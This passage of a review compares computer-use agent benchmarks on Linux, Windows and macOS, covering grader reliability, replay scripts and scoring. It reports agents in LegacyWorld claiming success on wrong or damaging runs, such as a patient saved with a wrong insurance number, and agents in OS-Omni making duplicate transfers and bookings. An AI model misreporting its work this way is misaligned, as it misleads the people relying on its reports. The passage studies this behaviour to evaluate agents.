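The newest agents are far more consistent on these tasks. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort five times on each of 50 OSWorld tasks that they had selected to represent the whole benchmark. It passed 42 tasks in all five runs and two tasks in four runs, and it never fully passed the other six. That gives a success rate of 87.2%, a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 84%.

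With only 50 tasks, the 84% has a margin of error of about ten points. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the contrast with Agent S3, which solved 42 points more of its tasks at least once than it solved every time, though that was over ten runs. On most short desktop tasks, GPT-6 Astra either succeeds every time or fails every time. The six tasks it never passed are worth checking for faulty graders.

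### Replaying actions without looking at the screen

If a task never changes, an agent can perform consistently without looking at the screen. D'Oro and colleagues at Meta showed this in May 2026 by replaying successful OSWorld runs by Claude Opus 4.6. They stored one sequence of clicks and keystrokes for each task, and a script repeated it without checking the screen. The script was about one megabyte and scored 71.1%, while Claude Opus 4.6 itself scored 70.6%. On 96 tasks from MobileWorld, a phone benchmark, recordings of Gemini 3 Pro scored 41.5% and the model itself scored 32.7%.

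A script that replays a model's recorded actions can score higher than the model itself because it needs only one successful run per task. If the model solves task i with probability p_i, the chance of getting at least one successful recording from k runs is 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. If the computer always starts in the same state and responds in the same way, that recording will work every time, so the script's expected score equals the model's pass@k. For a task that the model solves half the time, five runs have a 97% chance of producing a successful recording.

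OSWorld is less repeatable than this, because some tasks use live websites and programs take varying times to load. That could explain why the script's lead was only half a percentage point, or about two tasks. The lead would also be small if the team had recorded only a few runs per task, and with a single run the script would have no expected lead.

A score on fixed tasks can't distinguish an agent that reads the screen from one that has memorised the actions. This is a concern for OSWorld, because records of some agents' runs are public and could end up in a model's training data. But D'Oro and colleagues go too far when they conclude that fixed benchmarks largely measure whether the right sequence of actions is known. The script replays sequences that Claude first had to find by looking at the screen, so it can't solve any task that Claude never solved.

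Varying the starting state makes it possible to tell the two apart, so the team built DigiWorld, which has 387 types of task in 15 Android apps. The details of the task, the stored data, the app's appearance and the opening screen can all vary, giving more than 3.2 million combinations. Programs remove combinations in which the task would already be complete or would be impossible, such as a transfer from an account without enough money.

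On DigiWorld, the recordings scored 6.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.7%. The recordings worked mainly on simple tasks such as logging out, where the button is always in the same place. Claude's score was more than six times as high, so the model must be responding to what is on the screen. Its score can't be compared directly with its 70.6% on OSWorld, because the tasks and device type differ.

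Tests on altered desktops by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues support this for OSWorld itself. A recorded click on the dock would miss if the dock had moved to another edge of the screen, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's average success rate fell only from 70.2% to 67.5% on the altered desktops.

An app's appearance still affects agents' success more than it should. On DigiWorld, changing only an app's visual theme raised or lowered Claude's success rate on a task by an average of 16 percentage points. Some of this difference is chance, because two measured rates will differ a little even if the theme has no effect.

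### OSWorld tasks made harder over four rounds

Recordings don't help with a task that nobody has attempted before. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* starts from 100 OSWorld tasks and uses GPT-5.5 to rewrite each task and its grader in four successive rounds. Each new version keeps the central demand of the original but must add something measurable, such as more items to change, exact values to enter, a choice that depends on the file's contents, or a program feature that the earlier tasks didn't use.

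The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each agent met every condition. The last column gives the average score in round 4, including partial credit.

| Agent | Original tasks | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Average score, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 89 | 41 | 32 | 22 | 19 | 53.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80 | 38 | 29 | 22 | 16 | 49.3 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 78 | 34 | 26 | 20 | 13 | 44.6 |
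| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 73 | 35 | 35 | 19 | 16 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68 | 31 | 37 | 32 | 18 | 44.0 |

On average, the agents completed 77.6% of the original tasks and 16.4% of the tasks in round 4. The tasks were meant to get harder, so the drop doesn't prove that the agents had only learned OSWorld's tasks. The researchers excluded rewrites that changed a task's content without adding a new demand. Those rewrites would have tested for memorisation, since an agent that has the skill should do about as well on them as on the original.

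The original tasks used OSWorld's own graders, while every later round used new ones that check several conditions separately. More than two thirds of the total fall came in the first round, when both the tasks and the graders changed.

Results on the seven Thunderbird tasks suggest that the graders may have contributed to the fall in scores. The agents' average score on these tasks fell from 97% to 34% in the first round, then rose to 47% in the second, even though the tasks should have been harder. The researchers acknowledge that their graders can inspect less of Thunderbird's internal data than of most other programs'. When people judged 400 of Kimi's runs across the four rounds, they agreed with the new graders on 84% of them.

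The 50-step limit also matters more in the later rounds. By round 4, Qwen was using 47.1 steps on average, which means at least 70% of its runs lasted more than 40 steps. It may have reached the limit on tasks it could otherwise have finished.

The decline from 35.8% in round 1 to 16.4% in round 4 is easier to interpret because the type of grader stayed the same. It shows that agents that do well on short tasks often miss at least one condition when a task has many. They still earned about half of the available credit in round 4.

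The researchers used the runs of Kimi, Seed and Gemini to guide the rewriting, but not those of Qwen and GPT-5.5. Average scores fell by 33 points for the first three agents and by 25 for the other two. The tasks may have become slightly tailored to the first group's weaknesses, though those agents also started with higher scores. GPT-5.5 had the lowest average score in round 4, so it gained no obvious advantage from having written the tasks.

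### OpenComputer's generated tasks

*OpenComputer*, released in May 2026, has 1,000 entirely new tasks in 33 programs, all generated by AI. In one, the agent must create three nested collections in Zotero, a program for managing references. In a much harder one, it must arrange a piano piece for piano quartet in MuseScore, with specified notes for the viola and cello, and export the result.

The graders make 6.9 checks per task on average, and an agent succeeds only if it passes all of them. They read the programs' saved files and internal data, so whoever writes a grader must know where each program stores this information. For example, a grader for the photo program darktable initially rejected a correct run because it looked for tags in the wrong database file.

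To find grading errors, the developers ran an agent on 450 simpler practice tasks and had a language model judge the results independently. They traced 76 disagreements between the model and the graders to errors in the graders, and fixed 68 of them. On a separate set of 120 runs, the final graders agreed with human judges on 113, while a language model using screenshots and the record of the run agreed with them on 95.

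The developers set their results beside the OSWorld-Verified scores that had already been published for the same models.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OpenComputer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 68.3% | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 64.4% | −8.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 58.8% | −14.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 56.2% | 32.3% | −23.9 |
| GUI-Owl 1.5 8B | 52.3% | 5.7% | −46.6 |
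| EvoCUA 8B | 46.1% | 10.9% | −35.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 41.8% | 7.8% | −34.0 |

### Harder tasks or poor transfer

Every model scored lower on OpenComputer. Its tasks are probably harder, because the developers favoured tasks with many steps and rejected short or trivial ones. That would be enough to explain why GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored seven or eight points lower. These two models seem to have kept most of their ability when using programs that OSWorld doesn't include.

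GUI-Owl scored only four points below Qwen 3.5 27B on OSWorld-Verified, but nearly 27 points below it on OpenComputer. It also fell behind Qwen 3.5 9B on OpenComputer, after beating it by more than ten points on OSWorld-Verified. GUI-Owl's skills probably fit OSWorld's tasks and programs unusually well. Difficulty alone is a poor explanation, because harder tasks should lower all the models' scores but shouldn't so easily separate two that had scored about the same, or reverse the order of another pair.

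Another possible reason is that the two columns come from different harnesses. Developers usually publish OSWorld scores from a harness that suits their own model, while *OpenComputer* ran all the models itself. A small model trained on a particular format could lose many points in an unfamiliar one. Running GUI-Owl on OSWorld in OpenComputer's harness would show how much this matters.

A human baseline on the new tasks would help to separate difficulty from poor transfer, because people would also do worse on harder tasks. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark released in November with 300 tasks for computers, phones and the web, includes a human baseline. All three frontier models tested did better than people on its Linux tasks, which is good evidence that the strongest agents' ability on Linux extends beyond OSWorld's own tasks. On macOS, however, the best result was 25.6 points below the human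 score.

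## Windows and macOS: tests on other desktops and checks for unwanted changes

OSWorld's tasks run on Ubuntu, but most people work on Windows or macOS. Benchmarks for these systems mostly keep OSWorld's basic design, though some reset the machine faster or check for changes the user never requested.

### Windows Agent Arena from 2024 to 2026

*Windows AgentArena* (Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) adapts OSWorld to Windows 11. About two thirds of its 154 tasks began as OSWorld tasks. The team, mostly at Microsoft, changed the file paths, rewrote Linux commands for Windows and corrected some graders. The remaining tasks are new and more specific to Windows. Office tasks still use LibreOffice, not Microsoft Office.

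The Windows licence prevents the team from distributing a ready-made snapshot, so each tester downloads a trial copy and runs a script to prepare it. As a result, testers' machines probably differ more than they do with Ubuntu, where everyone can restore the same image.

The team's agent, Navi, completed 19.5% of the tasks in its best configuration, and people completed 74.5%. Recent systems mostly score between 60% and 70%. *OS-Helix* (2026) lists 66.2% for UI-Mate-27B, a specialised model, and 63.9% for its own 27B model. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) reports 64.8% for GPT-5, which was released in 2025, so current models could probably do better.

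*Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent score, 80.9%, for GPT-5.4 with an interface that combines code, the accessibility tree and the screen. The same model scored 71.9% with another interface. The 80.9% covers only 111 of the 154 tasks. Depending on the other 43, the score on the full set could be anywhere from 58% to 86%, so the result doesn't show that the agent has passed the human baseline.

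Some of what works on Linux carries over to Windows. *GUI-HARVEST* tuned a harness on OSWorld, then used it on Windows with only the necessary changes, such as Windows commands. GPT-5 scored 64.8% with the tuned harness, up from 50.9% with the original. The model in *OS-Helix* had no Windows training data, but training on Ubuntu raised its Windows score from 56.4% to 63.9%. In its failed runs, it often had the right plan but mixed in Linux-style commands.

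### WindowsWorld: office work across several programs

*WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 181 tasks that resemble professional work. Together they use 17 programs, including Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and 78% of the tasks need at least two.

The team described 16 occupations, such as accountant and software engineer, with their daily routines and usual programs. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, turned these descriptions into tasks. An automated stage then removed near-duplicates, tested web addresses, looked for missing files and clarified the success criteria. Four people rejected tasks that were ambiguous, depended on subjective judgement or needed unavailable software. Finally, a model created the files for the remaining tasks. Its spreadsheets had to include both rows that meet the user's condition and rows that don't, so an agent that skips the filtering gets the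 wrong result.

The tasks have four levels. The last column shows the results of the best agent, Gemini 3 Flash with screenshots and the accessibility tree.

| Level | Tasks | Type of task | Step limit | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | One program | 15 | 35.9% |
| 2 | 80 | Several programs in sequence | 25 | 17.5% |
| 3 | 50 | Several programs, with conditions or reasoning | 40 | 14.0% |
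| 4 | 12 | Impossible | 20 | 16.7% |

Tasks in the first three levels have about five checkpoints each. For example, a user wants to crop the image logo_raw.png to a square and e-mail the result. The checkpoints are that the image is open, it is square, the agent has saved it as logo_cropped.png, and this file is attached to an e-mail with the right subject. The user never mentions that file name, so an agent that chooses another could lose credit for a correct e-mail.

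The intermediate score is the average share of checkpoints reached. The final score is the share of tasks with the right end result. Both are graded by a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, rather than by a script that inspects the files. The model reads the record of the run and judges each checkpoint and the end result separately.

Li and colleagues compared this judge with two people on 100 tasks. Agreement was strong, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 for checkpoints and 0.83 for end results. Most errors came from information missing from the screenshots. The judge sometimes accepted an action that seemed to have worked because another window hid the real state, and sometimes rejected good work because the agent had minimised the window.

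Gemini 3 Flash reached 50.3% of the checkpoints but completed 37 of the 181 tasks (20.4%). To check whether task length alone explained the drop between levels 1 and 2, the team compared tasks from both levels that needed about 11 actions. The success rate was 46.2% for tasks in one program and 14.3% for tasks in several. Switching between programs therefore seems to be hard in itself, although these percentages could come from groups as small as 13 and 7 tasks.

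The comparison between models is much less convincing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed at most one task with any type of input, though it scored 62.9% on OSWorld-Verified. Li and colleagues attribute its weak results with screenshots to poor reading of the screen. A poor fit with the shared harness seems at least as likely an explanation, because the model failed almost all the single-program tasks too. The harness also typed by simulating key presses, which a Chinese input method on the virtual machine sometimes turned into the wrong text.

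Impossible tasks again reward agents that give up easily. An agent from the automation company UiPath got half of the impossible tasks right but scored 4.6% overall, because it often declared tasks incomplete.

### LegacyWorld: what a run leaves behind

Many older business programs can be used only through a graphical interface, and a mistake in one may stay in a patient's record or a payroll. *LegacyWorld*, from August 2026, therefore tests whether agents leave the computer in an acceptable state even when they fail. It has 28 Windows tasks, many of them in medical and administrative programs. Experts or staff confirmed that 18 of them reflect real work.

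Each task specifies the starting state, the intended result, and which changes the agent may and may not make. A run has six stages:

1. The harness starts a fresh Windows virtual machine from a fixed image and sets up the task.
2. It records the relevant files, database contents or window state. *LegacyWorld* calls this record a snapshot, but it serves for comparison, not for restoring the machine.
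3. The agent works until it reports an outcome, stops because the interface is not as expected, or reaches the 15-minute limit.
4. The harness records the state again, however the run ended.
5. Validators, which are this benchmark's graders, compare the two records and check any answer the agent returned.
6. The harness discards the temporary layer that holds all the changes from the run.

The grade combines the agent's own report with the validators' findings:

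- **Valid success:** the agent reports success, and the result is correct.
- **Invalid success:** the agent reports success, but the result is wrong or includes an unwanted change.
- **Valid failure:** the agent doesn't finish, but leaves the monitored state acceptable, which usually means unchanged.
- **Invalid failure:** the agent doesn't finish and leaves unwanted changes behind.

Atomicity is the share of runs that end in a valid success or a valid failure. The term comes from databases, where an atomic operation either completes or has no effect.

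#### A new patient with the wrong insurance number

In one task, the agent has to add a patient in DSWin, a program for dental practices. During one run, it reported success and returned a record with plausible personal and insurance details. The validator compared the patient database before and after the run. The new row was there, but one insurance number was 4212505 instead of 1234567890. This made the run an invalid success, and a real practice would have had the wrong number on file with no warning.

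If the agent had stopped before saving anything, the database would have been unchanged and the run would have been a valid failure. Someone would only have had to redo the task. If it had saved a half-completed record and then run out of time, the run would have been an invalid failure, and someone would have had to find and repair the record before redoing the task.

#### Six agents on 28 tasks

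The table shows the results when experts wrote the step-by-step instructions. Each agent attempted each task once.

| Agent | Valid success | Valid failure | Invalid success | Invalid failure | Atomicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 89.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 82.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 85.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 64.3% |
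| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 | 24 | 0 | 2 | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 100.0% |

Atomicity alone is of little use, because an agent that immediately gave up on every task would normally score 100%. GPT-5.4 came close to doing this. The harness probably didn't suit it, though *LegacyWorld* describes its behaviour as conservative. The tasks include adding two numbers in Calculator and saving a file in Notepad, which a model that scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified can surely do.

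Agents had reported success in 19 of the 24 invalid runs in the table. Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong in 3 of the 25 runs it reported as successes (12%), and Kimi K2.5 was wrong in 8 of 20 (40%).

Some of these errors did no damage. A run also counts as an invalid success if the agent looks up a patient and returns the wrong identifier, even if it changes nothing on the computer. The validators can also miss damage outside the files, records and settings they monitor.

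In a second experiment, a model wrote the instructions from a recording of an expert doing the task. With these instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 tasks, down from 22, but its atomicity stayed at 89.3%. Sonnet, Haiku and Kimi also completed fewer tasks with no change in atomicity. With the poorer instructions, these agents mostly failed more often without causing more damage.

### MacAgentBench: a fresh Mac in 30 seconds

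*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 676 tasks in 25 applications. Its virtual Mac runs inside a Docker container, an isolated package that holds a program and everything it needs. The virtual Mac can therefore run on an ordinary server, which makes it much easier to test many agents.

Resetting a Mac used to be slow. An earlier benchmark, macOSWorld, runs on Apple computers rented from Amazon, and restoring one between tasks takes about 15 minutes. Another, macOSArena, copies a disk image of about 40 GB for every container and takes about five minutes to start.

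Fu and colleagues use a method called copy-on-write. All the virtual machines share one 52 GB base image, which they read but never change. When an agent edits a file, the virtual machine stores the changed parts of the disk in a separate layer and reads them from there afterwards. Deleting the layer undoes all the changes.

Each running machine needs about 1 GB of extra disk space and starts in about 30 seconds. Startup for 676 tasks takes less than six hours in total, compared with 169 hours at 15 minutes per task. A server with 64 GB of memory can run seven machines at a time, which shortens the wait further.

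The virtual Mac lacks Apple's graphics hardware, so some visual effects look different. The team compared each task on the virtual Mac and on a real one, and left out any that behaved differently. The tasks are tied to one version of macOS, and an update could require changes to the graders.

#### Tasks and graders

The team started with 169 tasks and made four versions of each, with different wording and details such as names and dates. Of the 676 tasks, 124 involve only the graphical interface, 148 only the command line, and 404 both. In one task, the agent has to find the macOS version in Terminal, look up its release year in Safari, and create a reminder with that year as its due date.

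The graders are built like OSWorld's. Many use AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling programs, to read data directly from applications such as Calendar and Reminders.

The 140 tasks that involve several applications average 4.1 checkpoints each. For example, a task to create a calendar with three events has one checkpoint for the calendar and one for each event. Some checkpoints test whether the agent has left existing files alone, so two small models that stopped after one step earned 4.9% of the available credit without completing any task.

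To check the graders, the team ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the whole benchmark, read the log of every task, and found no wrong verdicts. This is a more thorough check than most benchmarks get, but it covers only the kinds of solution that one agent produced.

#### Working by screen and by command line

The team ran each model in up to three harnesses. The first allows only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The second, Agent S3, adds planning and can run code. The third, OpenClaw, runs inside the Mac and can use the command line, AppleScript and a library of "skills", which are prepared instructions for particular tools.

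| Model | Harness | Success rate | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen only | 39.2% | 48.5% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent S3 | 66.9% | 82.2% | 50.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenClaw | 73.7% | 85.2% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Screen only | 58.4% | 79.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Agent S3 | 58.9% | 79.3% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 60.7% | 82.8% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Screen only | 34.2% | 47.9% | 21.9% |
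| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Agent S3 | 54.3% | 70.4% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenClaw | 63.3% | 82.8% | 40.2% |

Claude and Gemini did far better when given more than the screen, but GPT-5.4 hardly improved. Much of OpenClaw's advantage came from its skills. On tasks covered by a skill, Claude scored 89.4% with OpenClaw and 84.3% with Agent S3. On tasks no skill covered, it scored 45.6% with OpenClaw and 48.8% with Agent S3.

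With OpenClaw, Claude and GPT-5.4 have similar pass@4 scores, but Claude's pass^4 is 20 points higher. Fu and colleagues conclude that the two models can solve about the same number of tasks, but that Claude is much more consistent.

The four attempts behind these scores are probably the four versions of each original task, not repeats of an identical task, because all the pass@4 and pass^4 figures in the table are whole multiples of 1/169. If so, pass^4 reflects both chance and how well an agent copes with new wording and details. That is arguably more useful than pass^k from repeated runs of one task, since people rarely give an agent exactly the same task twice, but the two scores aren't comparable.

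### What each grader can detect

WindowsWorld's judge checks the screen, MacAgentBench's scripts check particular facts, and *LegacyWorld*'s validators compare the computer before and after the run, so each method misses different problems.

| Situation | WindowsWorld | LegacyWorld | MacAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent completes only part of the task | Gives partial credit | Gives no partial credit, but checks for unwanted changes | Gives partial credit if the task involves several applications |
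| The agent saves a wrong value | Detects it if a screenshot shows it | Detects it if the validator monitors that value | Detects it if the script reads that value |
| The agent changes an unrelated file or record | Usually misses it | Detects it if the file or record is monitored | Detects it only if a checkpoint covers it |
| The agent wrongly reports success | Fails the task, with no separate category | Records an invalid success | Fails the task, with no separate category |

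Comparing records before and after a run is the best way to find unexpected damage, because the test writer doesn't have to predict exactly what the agent will break. But someone still has to decide which changes are harmless. Programs constantly write logs and temporary files, so a validator that rejected every difference would fail almost every run.

A before-and-after comparison also can't show what happened on someone else's server. *OS-Omni* therefore replaces commercial services with its own versions, whose data its graders can read. An agent submitted the same transfer twice in its banking application. In its travel application, an agent made five confirmed bookings, but one was a duplicate and a required booking was missing. A grader that only counted bookings would have passed that run.

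### Whether rankings hold across operating systems

*OS-Omni* offers the most direct comparison, because it ran the same models on 48 tasks for each desktop system, using only screenshots as input.

| | Linux | Windows | macOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.6% | 78.4% | 79.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.4% | 62.5% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.8% | 58.3% | 39.6% |
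| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62.5% | 22.9% | 16.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.8% | 6.3% | 8.3% |

Gemini scored highest on Linux, GPT-6 Astra on Windows and Claude on macOS. But the top three are close together, and with 48 tasks, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so chance could explain these changes in order. The reversal between the two weaker models is less likely to be due to chance. GLM-5.3 completed 3 more Linux tasks than DeepSeek, but only 3 Windows tasks to DeepSeek's 11.

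The drop from Linux to the other systems is much clearer. All three leading models scored at least 22 points lower on Windows and 31 points lower on macOS than on Linux, while people did slightly better on both. These results suggest that the choice between Linux and Windows matters more than Epoch AI's reviewers suspected. A likely reason is that developers train their agents mostly on Linux, which they can copy and run freely. The applications may also contribute, because *OS-Omni* hosts nine of its own browser-based programs on Linux, and these may be easier for agents than ordinary desktop software.

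Even on a single operating system, how models rank can depend on the harness. On MacAgentBench, GPT-5.4 scored 19 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 when both used only the screen, but 8 points lower when both used Agent S3.

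## OSWorld 2.0: workflows that take a person more than an hour

The median OSWorld task took people under two minutes, and the best agents now pass more than 80% of the repaired versions. XLANG Lab therefore built a successor with much longer tasks, *OSWorld 2.0*, which Xie and colleagues announced on 26 June 2026. It has 108 tasks, and its developers estimate that the median task would take a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored more than 83% on OSWorld-Verified, completed 20.6% of the new tasks at launch.

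### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one task, a user has attended the machine learning conference NeurIPS and given a talk at Stanford, and wants to claim back the registration fee, flights and accommodation. The agent starts with the reimbursement policy open in LibreOffice Writer and browser tabs for an e-mail service, a bank and the expense system. The instruction says where the documents are, but gives no amounts or account codes. The agent has to gather these from several places:

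- The policy lists an account code for each type of expense, such as 10120 for a flight to a conference.
- The receipts are in the user's e-mail. One from Airbnb lists $1,846.00 for four nights, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38 before it gives the total, $2,353.99, which is the amount to claim.
- The bank records confirm what the user actually paid.
- An earlier expense report contains the user's employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else.

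While the agent is working, a new e-mail arrives that changes the claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent should ask about it before submitting.

One published run, in which the agent filed an expense report, took 493 steps. The agent read the policy, opened receipts around step 100, found the employee number at step 139 and checked the bank records at step 249. It then wrote a Python script to assemble three evidence documents, filled in five expense lines and submitted the report.

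The run earned 76% of the available credit. It lost the rest because the agent used the wrong location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. These mistakes are small for a run of nearly 500 steps, but an accounts department might well have returned the claim. The published walkthrough doesn't show the agent reacting to the new e-mail or asking the user anything, so it is unclear how it handled the two parts of the task that differ most from ordinary form-filling.

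### Controlled websites and a simulated user

Live websites had made some of OSWorld's tasks unreliable, so OSWorld 2.0 uses 31 websites that its developers built or hosted. MailHub stands in for Gmail, for example, and VaultBank for an online bank. Most have invented names so that an agent doesn't open the real site by mistake. Before a run, the harness loads each site's starting data from a structured file. Afterwards, the grader reads the site's final data and any files the agent uploaded. Agents can still use the open web.

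Controlling the websites also lets the harness send e-mails and chat messages during a run. In ten tasks, these messages change what the user needs. In six others, something else changes during the run, such as the position of a pop-up that drifts across the screen while the agent is deciding where to click.

Six tasks test whether an agent asks for help when information is missing or wrong. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, plays the user and answers from a limited set of facts about the task. People checked its replies in 20 situations from each of 20 tasks and found all of them reasonable.

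According to the developers' labels, which overlap, 46 of the 108 tasks require the agent to combine several sources, 43 to infer something the instruction doesn't state, and 39 to resolve conflicting information. Thirty tasks involve editing media such as video, audio or 3D models.

A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks. They learned the software from tutorials and manuals, and drew on online discussions and their own work. Only a few tasks came from interviews with practitioners. The workflows are plausible, but they mostly reflect what these annotators thought professional work involves.

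The human times are also less certain than OSWorld's. Two annotators assigned each task a time range, such as 10–30 minutes or 2–5 hours, and the developers calculated an expected time from the midpoints. The paper gives no human success rate. Each task has so many requirements that skilled people would surely make mistakes too, so an agent that completes 40% of the tasks may be closer to human performance than it seems.

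### What the grader counts

Tasks have an average of 27.25 checkpoints, and the grader evaluates all of them on the final state. Binary completion requires an agent to pass every checkpoint, while the partial score also gives credit for unfinished tasks.

Mengqi Yuan, who co-led the project, said in a talk on *OSWorld 2.0* that checkpoints carry different weights. Entering a name correctly might earn little, while finding the information the whole task depends on earns much more. The grader doesn't check the order of the work, and an agent that gets an early part wrong can still earn credit for a later part.

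Scripts handle most of the grading. Model judges account for 11.53% of the total score and never more than half of the score for any one task. They answer yes-or-no questions about things that are hard to check with a script, such as whether an edited image meets the visual requirements. In a test on 20 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human graders on 98.5% of such checkpoints.

The developers checked every task in three stages. A coding agent wrote tests that ran the grader on the expected solutions. Two people then completed the task independently, looking for missing information, unclear instructions and badly weighted checkpoints. Finally, several frontier agents attempted it, which exposed unforeseen solutions. The developers revised tasks after any disagreement and removed those that remained impossible or ambiguous.

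These checks covered both unearned credit and correct work that was marked wrong. For example, if a user asks for the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the places along it, an agent could earn credit for a driving route.

Some errors probably remained. On a visa application task, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that the applicant's bank certificate showed $12,000 instead of the required $18,000, asked the user for a new one, checked it and submitted the application. It still lost some credit because the grader mishandled the format of an answer.

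The developers also had GPT-5.5 label the behaviour of four models, with people checking the labels. In 31–43% of runs, depending on the model, GPT-5.5 found signs that the recorded state might not match what the agent had apparently done, because of an expired session, a missing file or a scoring problem. This label is common enough to matter, though it is broad and covers more than wrong verdicts.

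The developers repair tasks by issuing a new, numbered release and leaving the old one unchanged. They advise against comparing scores from different releases. In the original OSWorld, repaired tasks replaced the old ones. Numbered releases solve the problem this caused, but only if people who publish scores say which release they used.

### Why 95% per checkpoint is not enough

If a task has 27 checkpoints and an agent has an independent 95% chance of passing each one, its chance of completing the task is 0.95^27, or about 25%. Over many such tasks, its average partial score would be about 95% and its binary completion rate about 25%.

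| Chance of passing each checkpoint | Partial score | Binary completion |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 6% |
| 95% | 95% | 25% |
| 99% | 99% | 76% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 97% |

In this model, raising accuracy on each detail from 95% to 99% triples the number of finished tasks but adds only four points to the partial score. An agent has to be extremely accurate on each detail to reliably finish tasks with many details.

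Real checkpoints are not independent. Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% at launch. If it had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with that probability, it would have completed about one task in 11 million, but it completed about one in five.

The main reason is that tasks differ in difficulty, so an agent may pass everything on one and almost nothing on another. One mistake can also cause several failures. If the agent never submits the expense report, every checkpoint that depends on the submitted report fails. If it misreads the policy, it may put the wrong code on several lines. As Yuan pointed out, some checkpoints depend on earlier work, because an agent can't calculate a total correctly without first collecting the right numbers.

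When failures cluster in this way, more tasks have none, so binary completion is much higher than it would be if checkpoints were independent and the partial score were the same.

The two scores together also show how much of the work an agent did on the tasks it failed. Completed tasks earn full credit, so the average credit on the others is (partial score − binary completion) / (1 − binary completion). For Opus 4.8, this is (54.8 − 20.6) / 79.4, so it did an average of 43% of the work on failed tasks, as weighted by the grader.

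### The launch experiment

The developers tested seven models with a limit of 500 steps and gave them only screenshots as input. Most models ran at their highest reasoning setting. In the "single" condition, an agent could take one action per step, while in the "batched" condition it could take several. The last column of the table shows the average cost of an attempt divided by the binary completion rate.

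| Model | Actions per step | Binary completion | Partial score | Steps per task | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | $72.40 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | $33.60 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | Batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95 | $25.50 | $196 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Single | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | $76.10 | $411 |
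| Claude Opus 4.7 | Single | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | $35.80 | $258 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 | $22.30 | $269 |
| MiniMax M3 | Single | 4.6% | 22.3% | 327 | $2.40 | $52 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Single | 4.6% | 22.1% | 179 | $6.60 | $143 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Single | 2.8% | 21.5% | 174 | $3.80 | $136 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had nearly the same partial score, but with batched actions Opus 4.7 completed about five more tasks per hundred. With one run per model and only 108 tasks, chance could explain both that gap and the two points that Opus 4.8 gained from batching.

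Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, the same as paying someone $45 an hour for 1.6 hours. But it finished only one task in five, and its user would have had to work out which ones it had finished. MiniMax M3 was by far the cheapest per completed task, but it couldn't finish 95% of the tasks.

The paper stresses how few tokens GPT-5.5 wrote, an average of 37,100 per task, which is a quarter of the number for Opus 4.7 with batched actions. But its cost per task was about three quarters of Opus 4.7's. Output tokens alone are a poor guide to cost, probably because developers also charge for what a model reads, including a long series of screenshots.

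Raising the step limit helped some agents much more than others. Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the project, lists results for limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks at all three limits. Opus 4.7, with one action per step, rose from 4.6% at 150 steps to 13.0% at 300, but only to 13.9% at 500. Its partial score rose from 20.3% to 39.8% and then 49.1%. The last 200 steps helped it make progress on tasks but seldom complete them.

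### Zero completions on the longest tasks

Completion fell as the estimated human time increased. The developers published figures for four models, which don't include Opus 4.8.

| Estimated human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45–90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
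| 90–137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
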